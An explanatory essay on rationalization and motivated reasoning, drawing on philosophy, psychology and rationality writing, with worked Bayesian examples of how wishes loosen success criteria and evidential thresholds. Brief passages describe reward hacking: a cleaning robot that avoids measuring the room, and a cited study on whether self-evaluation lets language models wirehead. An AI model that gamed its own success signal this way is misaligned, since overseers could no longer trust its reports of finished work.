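# Rationalization: how pursuing a goal can loosen the standards for judging it

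## What is rationalization, and what standards does it loosen?

Rationalization means seeking and accepting justifications for a conclusion one already favours, under the influence of something other than evidence for it. Philosophers and psychologists study it alongside motivated reasoning and self-deception, which overlap with it.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give an example in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. Dana buys a newspaper, and the man at the newsstand gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once. As she walks away with the money, she thinks that a man who can't count out change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that she has been overpaying because a couple of his papers were wet last week, and that surely almost everyone keeps wrong change when the mistake is in their favour. If she had seen another customer keep the $20, she would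 have thought it plainly wrong.

Most of Dana's reasons apply equally well to that other customer, but they would not persuade her in that case. The difference is that she wants the $20. On Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account, this desire makes her favour the conclusion that she may keep quiet, and it also produces the "excessively low and biased" standards by which she accepts her own excuses. She does not give the desire as one of her reasons.

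Schwitzgebel and Ellis call such an influence a distorting factor, and it need not be greed. Their second character, a graduate student named Mitchell, loathes Kant's prose, so he accepts the first hostile commentary he finds and never looks for a charitable one. Racial bias can also be a distorting factor, as can loyalty to a home team or to something one said yesterday. A favoured conclusion is any conclusion the reasoner wants to reach, whatever her motive. A person who offers a reason she knows to be false is lying rather than rationalizing, because a rationalizer must accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that her reasons support what she believes.

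### Motivated reasoning and self-deception

Motivated reasoning is any reasoning in which what the reasoner wants to be true affects the process or the result. Rationalization is the part of it that produces justifications, but motivated reasoning can also occur without them. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes an experiment in which researchers persuaded some people that brushing their teeth was bad for their health and others that it was good. The first group then reported having brushed less often in the recent past. Their recall had shifted in a convenient direction, although they had not argued for anything.

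Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against one's evidence because one wants it to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers dispute almost everything about it, including the definition, partly because it is hard to see how one person could be both the deceiver and the deceived. A standard example is Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of what she knows suggests otherwise. Allison might reach this belief by building an argument for it, in which case she also rationalizes. She might also reach it without any argument, by no longer opening the school's letters.

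A person can also rationalize without deceiving herself in this sense. Her biased reasoning can lead her to a conclusion that is true and supported by her evidence, but leave her more confident in it than she should be. In *Motivated reasoning and the ethics of belief*, Ellis (2022) lists rationalization, self-deception and wishful thinking as kinds of motivated reasoning. This classification seems right as long as the kinds can overlap. Dana is plausibly both rationalizing and deceiving herself, since her own view of what other customers ought to do counts against what she now believes.

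Rationalization often happens without the reasoner noticing, but it doesn't have to, because people who approve of a bias have little need to hide it from themselves. Cusimano and Lombrozo report in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* that, under some conditions, people reject impartiality as a norm and approve of motivated reasoning.

D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, raises a different doubt, about whether the rationalizer believes her conclusion. D'Cruz contrasts the rationalizer with Daria, a friend of the philosopher Adam Elga. Daria conceded that the studies Elga showed her were strong evidence against astrology, and she had no counterevidence, but she kept believing in it because, she said, believing made her happy. Evidence doesn't constrain Daria's belief at all, but it partly constrains a rationalizer throughout. D'Cruz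 thinks the best explanation is that the rationalizer is pretending, acting as if truth were guiding her deliberation. This view is closer to Schwitzgebel and Ellis's than it looks, because they require only an acceptance that may be weak and short-lived.

### Two tests for rationalization

Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two counterfactual tests for rationalization. Under Test A, rationalization is likely if the person would have stayed about as confident without those reasons, either by finding others or by giving up on reasons. Under Test B, it is likely if the person would not have thought the reasons good enough without the preference. Dana meets both tests. Without the wet newspapers she would have thought of something else, and if she hadn't wanted the money she would have found the whole series of excuses feeble.

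The authors call the tests diagnostic and don't use them as a definition, because the tests can miss rationalization and can also flag people who aren't rationalizing. A determined rationalizer may drop her conclusion if she can't find even a minimally plausible reason for it, so Test A would miss her. Another may happen to find an excellent argument that would have satisfied her even if she had never cared about the answer, so Test B would miss her. A mathematician who has two sound proofs of a theorem could be flagged wrongly, because she would be just as confident with only one of them.

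A further difficulty is that rationalization comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe Miguel, who is moderately confident that his belief is reasonable but would lean only slightly towards that view if he had no preference. They see no sharp line between his case and Dana's, and they warn that it is often hard to tell how far a person has rationalized, even in one's own case.

### When reasons may come second

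Dana's mistake was not that she reached her conclusion before looking for reasons. In another of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's examples, an ice cream manufacturers' advocacy group publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A sensible reader decides in advance that the study is poor, then looks for the flaw. She soon concludes, on rather light evidence, that healthier people probably ended up in the group that ate the ice cream.

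The reader has good grounds for her suspicion, although from the outside she looks a good deal like Dana at the newsstand. Who paid for the study and how unlikely its result is both bear on whether it has a flaw. Her prior, the probability she gives the claim before seeing the new evidence, is very low, so one ordinary-looking study should leave her posterior, the probability she gives it afterwards, low as well. If she owned shares in a frozen yogurt company, it would no longer be obvious whether her suspicion came from these grounds or from her financial interest.

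Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow for other respectable searches of this kind. Someone may be rightly certain that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person and use her organs to save five others, and only afterwards look for the argument that explains why. A person may also start out biased, look into the question, and by luck find fully satisfactory grounds that become the new basis for the belief. They call this basis shifting, and a rationalizer would like to describe her own reasoning the same way.

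### The two standards

A student has a thesis chapter due on Friday. On Monday she decides that the draft will be finished when all four parts exist, she has checked every quotation, and a reader from outside the field could follow the argument. This is her success criterion, meaning what would count as having met the goal. To find out whether an outsider could follow the argument, she decides to have two friends from other departments read the chapter and tell her what they think it claims. This is her evidential threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before she accepts a claim. By Thursday night she has checked no quotations, and neither friend has replied.

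She can still conclude that night that the draft is finished. She might decide that checking quotations belongs to revision, so a chapter with unchecked quotations counts as a finished draft. Or she might keep Monday's definition but ask for less proof. She rereads her introduction, finds it clear, and concludes that any outsider would too. The first move loosens the success criterion, and the second loosens the evidential threshold. Both are standards, and changing either one because of the conclusion it would then allow is standard shifting. If her supervisor had told her on Wednesday that nobody checks quotations at this stage, she would have had a better reason for the first change.

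The two moves lead to different errors. After the first, the student may believe nothing false about her chapter, since she knows the quotations are unchecked. The error comes when she or her supervisor keeps using "finished" as though it still had Monday's meaning. After the second, the goal is unchanged, but her belief that she has reached it may be false. A note of Monday's definition would be enough to reveal the first move, but to reveal the second she would also need to have written down what evidence she meant to wait for.

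People can raise a threshold as well as lower it. If one friend now replies that the chapter is confusing, the student may decide that the friend's opinion hardly counts because he read it on a train. No single threshold is right for every case, since it is reasonable to ask for more proof when a mistake would do more harm. This gives anyone who moves a threshold a reasonable-sounding justification.

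Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention only Dana's epistemic standards, but her reasoning seems to contain both kinds of loosening. She accepts, without evidence, the factual claim that almost everyone keeps wrong change. She also stretches the standard of fair dealing when she calls the outcome fair, because she lets a couple of damp newspapers offset $19.

### Epistemic and instrumental rationality

Whether the student has been irrational depends on the kind of rationality. Epistemic rationality is believing what the evidence supports, to the degree that it does. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition, reproduced in the Harvard course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), also includes not believing what is improbable given one's evidence. A person is instrumentally rational when she adopts "suitable means to her ends", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental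 Rationality* (2013).

Handing in the chapter on Friday with its quotations unchecked may be instrumentally rational, if lateness would hurt the student more than a few wrong page numbers. She can do so while accurately believing that the chapter falls short of what she set out to write. She fails epistemically only if she persuades herself that it doesn't. The two kinds of rationality diverge more sharply in Daria's case, because her belief in astrology may well make her happier but, by her own admission, has no support.

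Some philosophers hold what Kelly calls the instrumentalist conception, on which epistemic rationality is simply instrumental rationality in the service of one's cognitive goals. A person may instead hold an epistemic commitment, a standing policy of following the evidence that she does not reconsider whenever an exception would serve some other goal. Daria clearly has no such policy, though Dana may think she has one.

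### From Bacon to Kunda

Francis Bacon wrote in *New Organon* in 1620 that "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes". Another of his aphorisms, which *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) uses as its epigraph, describes how people bend everything to fit an opinion once they have settled on it. Bacon says this may happen because the opinion is already accepted or because it is pleasing. Psychologists have struggled to tell these two causes apart.

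The present sense of "rationalization" goes back to the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones, who read a short paper on rationalization in everyday life at the first psychoanalytical congress, in Salzburg in 1908. Jones (1913) reprinted the paper, possibly with changes, in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*. He claims there that nobody will admit to having deliberately acted irrationally, and that people instead supply "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". He first separates explanations meant for oneself ("evasions") from those meant for one's circle ("rationalisations"), then suggests calling both "rationalisations".

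One of Jones's examples is a man from a Baptist family who makes a show of weighing the evidence for his church but needs only the slightest pretext to join it. A man from a Catholic family hears the same arguments and rejects them with scorn. Jones explains that a person's surroundings make the arguments for the local belief look more reasonable, which amounts to a lowered evidential threshold. Another of his examples would suit Test A. Doctors had once given valerian for hysteria on the theory that its smell drove a wandering uterus back into place. They kept prescribing it after the theory was abandoned, and teachers of neurology now told their students that the drug was an "antispasmodic". Jones relied on cases like these and on Freud's theory of hidden causes, without any experiments. Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited the Salzburg paper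 with giving psychoanalysis "an indispensable term".

Kunda reviewed a large experimental literature in 1990, and her framework is still the usual starting point. She defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she sorts motives by their aim. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda interprets the evidence as showing that accuracy goals usually make people think harder and use the methods they consider most appropriate, while directional goals make them use the methods they consider most likely to produce the answer they want. People with accuracy goals may still use a bad method because they think it is a good one.

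People can have both goals at once. In a 1976 experiment that Kunda describes, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as one would expect if they wanted an accurate impression. They also liked that person better. Some researchers say that all reasoning is motivated, because the wish to be accurate is itself a motive. Hutmacher and colleagues note that most researchers reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is stronger, and that is the sense used here.

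Kunda argues that people with a directional goal, meaning those who want to reach a particular conclusion, try to construct a justification for it that would convince a dispassionate observer. They search memory for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion and sometimes combine these into new beliefs. They draw the conclusion only if they find enough support, which limits the goal's influence. This process gives them an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrows, because they don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Some fairly direct evidence is that people whom researchers led to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behaviour.

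People's views shift only a little, which shows that rationalization has limits. A group of mostly extraverted students, told that introversion brings academic success, rated themselves as less extraverted than other students rated themselves, but still as extraverts. In a 1959 experiment, people whom the researchers had induced to describe a boring task as very enjoyable later rated it 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. Kunda concludes that people will believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". These small shifts are only indirect evidence that people search their memories in a biased way, and she considers a rival explanation, that making the extreme statement simply pulls the later rating towards it. But attitudes don't change when people have no choice about making the same statements, which would not be expected if that explanation were right.

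If Kunda is right, people can lower an evidential threshold only so far, and it will often be easier to bend a vague success criterion. A 1989 study in her review supports this. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people's tendency to rate themselves above average is stronger for ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, which people can define by whatever they are good at. The tendency shrank when the researchers asked them to use specific definitions.

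## How can pursuing a goal loosen the test of whether it was met?

Suppose the student with the thesis chapter marks her own draft out of 100. She has decided that 80 is good enough to hand in, and she gives the current draft 60. She will feel done when her mark reaches the pass mark, and she has been looking forward to that feeling all week. She could get it by spending ten hours revising the draft up to 80, or by taking a moment to lower the pass mark to 60.

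The feeling depends on how good she thinks the draft is and how good she requires it to be. Raising the draft by twenty points closes the gap as well as lowering the requirement by twenty, but revising takes her half an hour a point. Suppose that relief works as a reward, making whatever she did just before it a little more likely next time. Psychologists and computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. It would reinforce lowering the requirement as well as revising, depending on which she had done. Over several chapters, lowering the requirement could become the first thing she thinks of on a Thursday night, without her ever deciding to cheat.

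She could also keep her success criterion, the pass mark, unchanged but loosen her evidential threshold by giving the whole chapter an 80 based only on its introduction.

The shortcut works only if she controls the standard and nothing outside her contradicts the signal too soon. If an examiner marks the chapter and the university sets the pass mark, lowering her own requirement will leave her with a failed chapter. She would also feel little relief if she clearly remembered cutting the pass mark in order to feel it. She would feel more if she had a reason to think 60 was the sensible figure all along, which rationalization presumably provides.

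### Goal indicators

Anna Salamon (2010), in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, asks the reader to imagine designing an intelligent mind with an internal indicator that it has met a goal. The mind then does more of whatever sets off the indicator. Some of these actions will serve the goal, but others, which Salamon calls "wireheading patterns", will set off the indicator without reaching the goal. The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments from the 1950s. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards such as food.

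If the indicator is a sense of having status, the creature can raise it by gaining status, by surrounding itself with people who agree with it, or by convincing itself that it has understood important matters others missed. Salamon writes that the creature would act as though "believing makes it so".

People don't need an electrode for this, because they have learned to find many things rewarding. Smiles and sugar are rewarding from the start, and with experience people also come to find things that predict them rewarding, such as a particular person's esteem or their own skill in number theory. In Salamon's examples, complicated reasoning ends in a convenient conclusion. Someone who values doing high-quality research concludes that his latest theory is important enough to build a career on. Someone who wants to keep his job and also do as much good as possible concludes that he can do the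 most good by keeping his job.

Salamon gives the example of a person who values having accurate views. Believing that their views are accurate is rewarding, so they conclude that they were right all along. On Salamon's account, even an accuracy goal has an indicator, the feeling of being right, that a person can trigger without checking anything.

Other examples concern goals more than facts. A two-fingered typist who values effective methods decides that his method is effective and not worth changing. A man who is afraid to approach anyone decides that he doesn't care about dating anyway. The typist has arguably lowered his standard for what counts as effective, while the other man has dropped his goal, so he no longer falls short of it.

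Salamon says the problem goes beyond conscious wishful thinking, because reinforcement also shapes how people approach a question, what they read about it and whom they discuss it with. They ask for critiques from people likely to praise them and prefer to play against opponents they often beat. They go through the motions of studying and feel good about their diligence, but pay little attention to the results. A student who does this is in effect judging her studying by whether she sat at her desk, rather than by whether she learned anything.

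Salamon thinks such habits arguably make people worse off, even by the measure of their own reward signals, which would be more plentiful in the long run without them. She explains why the habits persist partly by hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give rewards close at hand far more weight than later ones, but more by "local hill-climbing". A climber in fog who only ever steps uphill will end up on the nearest small hill, because the way to the mountain begins by going down. Similarly, someone with an unpaid bill feels better not thinking about it, and the relief of having paid it comes only after a few unpleasant minutes. Salamon guesses that the simple systems behind most human learning can't find a path that gets worse before it gets better, although a person who deliberately looks for one can. The student faces a similar dip, since her first hour of revision may well turn up new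 faults and lower her mark from 60 to 55.

### Avoiding the test

A person can also keep a standard but avoid applying it. *Evaluation Avoidance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who watches a television series for hours while her tax return is still undone. If she reflected, she would correctly judge that she was wasting her time, and she would feel bad. Watching the series keeps her from reflecting. When she stops watching, she feels worse than before, so she goes back to it.

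The post compares her to a cleaning robot that always measures accurately how clean the room is. In a very dirty room, every reading is bad, and cleaning would take a long time to improve it. A robot that maximizes near-term reward might therefore keep checking whether it has enough detergent, because it takes fewer readings of the room while doing so.

Salamon also describes this sort of avoidance, which she calls "ugh fields". She adds that when a subject is unusually confusing, people may avoid thinking about it or rush to a fake "solution", and that they avoid it more when their ignorance is more painful. Avoiding a test and loosening it can look alike from the outside, but they should leave people with different beliefs. If asked, the woman with the tax return would probably admit she hasn't done it, whereas the student who has lowered her pass mark would say her chapter is finished.

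Some choices both avoid a test that might go badly and substitute an easier one. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* describes Alice, who wants to be successful but acts to raise her sense of success, her "success-o-meter". A rejection from a prestigious university would lower it, so she applies to a worse one that is sure to take her. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) describes a more general tendency for people to choose goals and plans that fit identities such as "I'm successful", and to look away from evidence that might falsify those identities.

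The post suggests that Alice's other wishes keep her from inventing ever easier criteria. She feels a twinge of guilt because her friend might think it cowardly not to apply to the better university, so she applies, although she expects this to lower the meter's reading. This is a conjecture about an invented person, and the friend looks like a weak safeguard. Alice responds to her own impression of what the friend thinks, and she could change that impression or find a friend who is easier to impress. In the comments, the author says that people reward-hack themselves all the time, and that the puzzle is why they don't do it "literally to death". One reader answers that people care about doing the real thing. An agent that judged a proposed change of goal by its current goal might refuse the change, but Alice judges by the meter's reading.

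### What can reward change in the brain?

Pleasant feelings can't strengthen just any belief, or people would believe whatever they liked. Scott Alexander, Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth have each tried to explain both why people hold self-serving beliefs and what limits those beliefs. Their accounts are hypotheses about the brain, which they support with everyday cases and what is known about learning systems, not with experiments of their own.

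In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander gives the example of someone who visits Lion Country and gets mauled. That person should become less inclined to plan such trips. Seeing a lion is also unpleasant, but if the visual cortex learned from that displeasure, it would learn not to recognize lions, and the next one would eat the visitor. Alexander infers that pleasure and displeasure train the brain regions that mainly guide behaviour, but not those that mainly work out what the world is like.

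The boundary between behaviour and finding things out is fuzzy, because some actions serve to gather information. Examples are turning to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion and opening a budgeting program when you suspect you are behind on your taxes. Alexander speculates that the brain handles taxes, which are a novel problem for it, partly with regions that reward can train. If it used only those regions, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. If reward could train even 5 per cent of the process, they could at least learn not to check. Judging whether a favoured political programme has worked likewise involves choosing which sources to consult, how much attention to give each, how far to update on each contrary fact, and whether to make excuses.

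In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answered several objections from readers. Some thought that reward alone would teach people to see lions, since a ruined day is much better than being eaten. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell before he retires. Green arrows make him feel rich and red ones make him feel poor, and he never suffers for misreading them, yet he doesn't start to see red arrows as green. This is a good reply to the claim that final consequences keep each perception accurate. It doesn't show that reward has no effect on vision, because Alexander allows that a change large enough to flip the arrow might make the man's sight worse in other ways.

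Another commenter corrected the anatomy. The inferotemporal cortex, which helps direct attention within a visual scene, seems to get its own reward signal when something scary or exciting happens, so noticing a lion is rewarding for that region. Deciding to open an email probably depends on other regions, which respond to the main signal that life is going well. Another suggestion was that the speed of feedback explains the difference, since a person soon finds out if he is wrong about a lion but can avoid finding out about his taxes for a long time.

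In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes gives reward a narrower role. In his model, the brain corrects its picture of the world whenever a prediction fails, so someone who opens his wallet and finds no cash accepts this, however much he had hoped for some. Wishes can still affect beliefs by influencing what a person looks at, reads and attends to. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't simply decide to believe it, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking too hard about what he was doing. He would then come to believe it sincerely.

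Byrnes also explains why people give up early when they look for flaws in their own plans. A person working out how to open a coconut keeps the pleasant thought of the open coconut in mind while she looks for steps that lead to it. But when she looks for reasons a widget she designed might fail, she has to keep its failure in mind, which is unpleasant throughout, so she will be inclined to quit "at the slightest excuse". Organizations often give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail.

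A parent whose child is late home is a clear exception, imagining one disaster after another without wanting any of them. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, like attention to an itch, which the reward system doesn't control. He also notes that few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. Getting wet when they are wrong trains them to check, whereas a wrong political opinion usually does them no direct harm.

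Feelings may affect concepts as well as searches. Byrnes thinks that the brain groups things partly by the feelings they evoke. For example, a person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is apt to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Byrnes doesn't discuss success criteria, but "finished" and "good enough" seem to work the same way, so a writer who badly wants to be rid of a draft might more easily count it as finished.

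Wentworth, in *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, proposes a conflict between two planning processes. In his example, he is playing the computer game Civ at ten in the evening and knows that he should get ready for bed. A short-sighted process in his brain, searching for anything that will keep the good feeling going, produces thoughts until one satisfies a second process that handles long-term goals and reputation. It may be enough to think that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, or that half an hour won't matter. Wentworth suggests that general long-range planning is a recent development in human evolution, and that the two processes haven't yet evolved to work together well. Motivated reasoning would then be a harmful side effect of a useful change. He rejects the common view that it exists because it helps people to negotiate.

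Byrnes replied in a comment that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, any more than people's inability to fly does. He argues that an algorithm that searches for thoughts that seem good will naturally learn to drop the unpleasant ones. Researchers could in principle test this disagreement by studying other animals. If Wentworth is right, motivated reasoning should be rare or absent in animals that don't make general long-range plans, while Byrnes expects it in other mammals too. But Byrnes sees no evidence either way, and he asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse ever does it.

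Another commenter objected that Wentworth's account should apply only where there is a short-term reward. But gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket and competitors overrate their chances, apparently without gaining anything from it, "unless the belief itself somehow counts as a benefit". On Salamon's account the belief does count as a benefit, because believing that you are about to win can set off the indicator for winning.

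The accounts therefore disagree about how directly a wish can affect a belief. Alexander allows reward to change how much a person updates on a fact they are considering, whereas in Byrnes's account of motivated reasoning, reward mostly changes which facts they consider. One could try to test this difference by giving people with opposite wishes the same evidence and no chance to look for more. If their beliefs still moved apart, that would somewhat support Alexander's account, but not decisively, because people can also focus on different parts of the same evidence.

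### Belief as a decision

In a comment that Alexander reprinted, someone who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments proposed that a thought gets attention according to the probability that it is right multiplied by the value of its being right. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) develops a related idea into a full model in which people unconsciously choose their beliefs by expected value.

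The model has two stages. In the first, the brain uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, to combine its prior with the new evidence into a posterior. In the second, it works out what accepting the claim would be worth if the claim were true and if it were false, does the same for rejecting it, and weights these four values by the posterior. The option with the higher expected value becomes the person's conscious belief. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain if God exists. He suggests that people may already choose beliefs in the way Pascal recommended, without knowing it.

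An evidential threshold follows from the rule. Let *p* be the posterior probability that the claim is true. Let *a* be the gain from accepting the claim if it is true, meaning the value of accepting it minus the value of rejecting it in that case. Let *b* be the corresponding gain from rejecting it if it is false. Accepting has the higher expected value when

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

and, provided that *a* + *b* is positive, this is the same as

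*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the person accepts the claim when its probability is above 50 per cent. Suppose that believing it brings a comfort worth 0.6, whether or not it is true. The comfort makes accepting a true claim more attractive, so *a* rises to 1.6. It also offsets part of the loss from accepting a false one, so *b* falls to 0.4. The threshold drops to 0.4 / 2, or 20 per cent. A person whose evidence makes the claim 30 per cent likely would have rejected it without the comfort, but now accepts it on the same evidence.

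Rigoli uses an addition of this kind, which he calls a confirmation bonus, to model people's attachment to beliefs they have already endorsed. They may want to identify with a group or to appear confident, and changing their minds would work against either aim. A penalty for holding a belief can have the opposite effect, making people less willing to accept it. In Rigoli's example, Sally watches an interview with a respected climatologist and unconsciously raises her estimate of the probability of climate change, but she consciously goes on rejecting it because her friends ridicule people who worry about it. If *a* and *b* both start at 1, a penalty of 0.6 for believing would raise her threshold to 80 per cent.

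Wanting a claim to be true has no effect by itself in this model. If the student's chapter is clear, she benefits whether or not she believes it is, so the benefit cancels out of the comparison between believing and not believing. Only a reward for believing, such as the relief of being done, moves the threshold. The model therefore predicts no general optimism bias. Rigoli counts this in its favour, because studies of whether people overrate the probability of what they want have had mixed results, and he prefers it to a model in which a wish raises the prior.

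He considers the evidence on unequally harmful errors more consistent. In a 2009 study by Harris and colleagues, people read about a child who picked and ate fruit from an orchard where some of the apples were deadly, and estimated the probability that the child had picked a poisonous one. Their estimates were higher when they were told that the father could put up a fence based on their judgment than when he could do nothing. This fits the model's emphasis on the harm each error does, but it is not an example of comfort distorting a belief. If missing a real danger is so harmful that *a* is 4 while *b* is 1, the threshold is again 20 per cent, and it is sensible to act on a one-in-five chance that a child will be poisoned. Because the formula gives the same threshold for caution and for comfort, we can't tell from the threshold alone which of them is at work.

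The model also implies that a large enough reward could make a person believe anything. With *a* and *b* at 1, a comfort of 1 brings the threshold to zero. Rigoli considers someone offered a billion dollars to believe that Putin is the president of the United States, and avoids the absurd prediction by assuming an upper limit on how much any payoff can count. The limit works only if it keeps the comfort smaller than *b*. A strong wish to be accurate helps, because it makes both *a* and *b* larger. If they are 5 instead of 1, a comfort of 0.6 lowers the threshold only from 50 to 44 per cent.

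Rigoli presents the paper as a theoretical clarification and doesn't claim to have shown that motivation affects belief. He concedes that the model is flexible enough to be partly a "just so" story. The model is useful here because it separates the probability a person assigns to a claim from the probability she requires before accepting it, and a wish could affect either.

### Where a wish can enter

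Wanting a conclusion to be true can change a person's standard for accepting it, meaning how much evidence she needs. It can also change which evidence she looks for, when she stops looking and how she weighs what she finds. These other effects change how probable the conclusion seems to her, so she can come to accept it without changing her standard.

The loophole in Byrnes's model is the search for evidence, and Salamon describes an example of it: people who request critiques from those likely to praise them. If the student wants to know whether an outsider could follow her chapter, she can send it to the two friends who have always liked her writing. They may answer sincerely, and she may weigh their answers fairly, but her choice of readers has already made a favourable result more likely.

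Stopping at the first approval can greatly affect the result even if she chooses her readers at random. Suppose half of all outsiders would find the chapter clear. If she asks one, she has a one in two chance of hearing that it is. If she asks up to three and stops at the first who approves, the chance is seven in eight. Wentworth's late-night player similarly stops searching for excuses when he finds one that works.

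Once she has the evidence, she can still give it too much or too little weight, as Alexander suggests people do when they make excuses for a contrary fact. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that the chapter is clear, that approval is twice as likely if it is clear as if it isn't, and that criticism is twice as likely if it isn't. One approving friend and one critical friend should leave her at 50 per cent. If she ignores the critic because he read the chapter on a train, she ends up at 67 per cent.

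Whether 67 per cent is enough depends on her threshold. Suppose handing in a confusing chapter would be bad enough that *b* is 4 and *a* is 1. She should then wait until she is 80 per cent sure. If the relief of believing she has finished is worth 1 to her, *a* becomes 2 and *b* becomes 3, and the threshold falls to 60 per cent. She now concludes that the chapter is clear. If she had listened to both friends, she would have been only 50 per cent sure, which is below even the loosened threshold.

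## Would a perfectly rational agent loosen its own standards?

The student relaxes her standards because she is tired and wants relief. A perfectly rational agent, as decision theorists define it, has no such weakness. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent can't expect to raise its confidence by choosing its evidence cleverly, and it usually has no reason to avoid evidence it can get without giving anything up. It may still loosen its success criterion, depending on whether it wants something in the world or only its own signal of success, and on which goal it uses to judge a change of goal.

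### Planning to become more confident

Suppose the student were an agent of this kind, 50 per cent confident that her chapter is clear. She sends it to a friend who has always liked her writing and approves of 90 per cent of clear chapters and 80 per cent of confusing ones. She has an 85 per cent chance of hearing approval, but it would raise her confidence only to 53 per cent, because this friend approves of nearly everything. Criticism, which has a 15 per cent chance, would lower it to 33 per cent. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 50 per cent, the same as her original confidence.

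The same holds for any claim *H* and any evidence *E* that she might or might not see:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* given *E*) × *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* given not-*E*) × *P*(not-*E*)

The left side is her prior, and the right side is the average of her possible posteriors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, concludes in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that no plan can make a Bayesian expect to end up more confident. If seeing something would raise her confidence, failing to see it must lower it. His example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. At most one of a wicked life and a virtuous life can be evidence of guilt, but Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers treated both as proof, arguing that witches pretend to be good.

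Even a rational agent that strongly expects good news can't become more confident before it arrives. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst who starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that a trial's chance of success is exactly one half and that it could be anything. Five successes in a row make the analyst 84 per cent confident of the second hypothesis. A sixth success has a probability of 80 per cent and would raise this confidence to 90 per cent, while a failure would lower it to 60 per cent. Weighted by probability, the average is still 84 per cent, because a failure is less likely but would change the analyst's confidence by much more.

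Some philosophers have thought that a person could get around the rule by reading selectively. Derek Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, replies that a reader who expects such a book to contain impressive arguments should already have taken them into account. The book will raise her confidence only if its arguments are better than she expected, and they may be worse. Salow compares her to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The juror knew that the prosecutor would mention only incriminating facts, so a case of average strength shouldn't move her much.

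The rule limits average confidence, but an agent can improve its chance of reaching a particular threshold. Suppose the student will accept that her chapter is clear once she is 60 per cent confident, and that a randomly chosen reader approves of two-thirds of clear chapters and one-third of confusing ones. If she asks one reader, she has a 50 per cent chance of ending at 67 per cent confidence. If she asks up to three, stopping as soon as she reaches 67 per cent, her chance rises to 61 per cent, but she may instead get three criticisms, which would leave her at 11 per cent. Even with unlimited readers, her chance couldn't exceed 75 per cent, because her average confidence must stay at 50 per cent. Whenever she reaches 67 per cent, the evidence supports that figure, provided she has counted every critic.

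The rule also requires the agent to know what its evidence is. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring numbers. In one version, she gets a slightly longer look whenever the number is odd, which lets her read it exactly, but she doesn't notice that the look is longer. If the number is odd, she becomes certain that it is odd. If it is even, two of the three numbers she can't rule out are odd, so she becomes 67 per cent confident that it is odd. Her confidence was 50 per cent before she looked, and she could have known that it would rise either way.

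Philosophers disagree about whether real evidence is ever like this. Salow thinks such cases show that agents can always tell what their evidence is, since otherwise they could bias their own inquiries at will. *Updating for Externalists* accepts that people can be unsure what their evidence is, and proposes a different updating rule for those cases.

Salow sets aside people who plan to forget how they got their evidence, who exploit their own known irrationality, or who change their standards for assessing evidence. The rule about averages doesn't rule out any of these cases, because it assumes that the agent will process its evidence correctly. For the same reason, it can't show that an agent would want to keep doing so.

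### Arguments written from the bottom up

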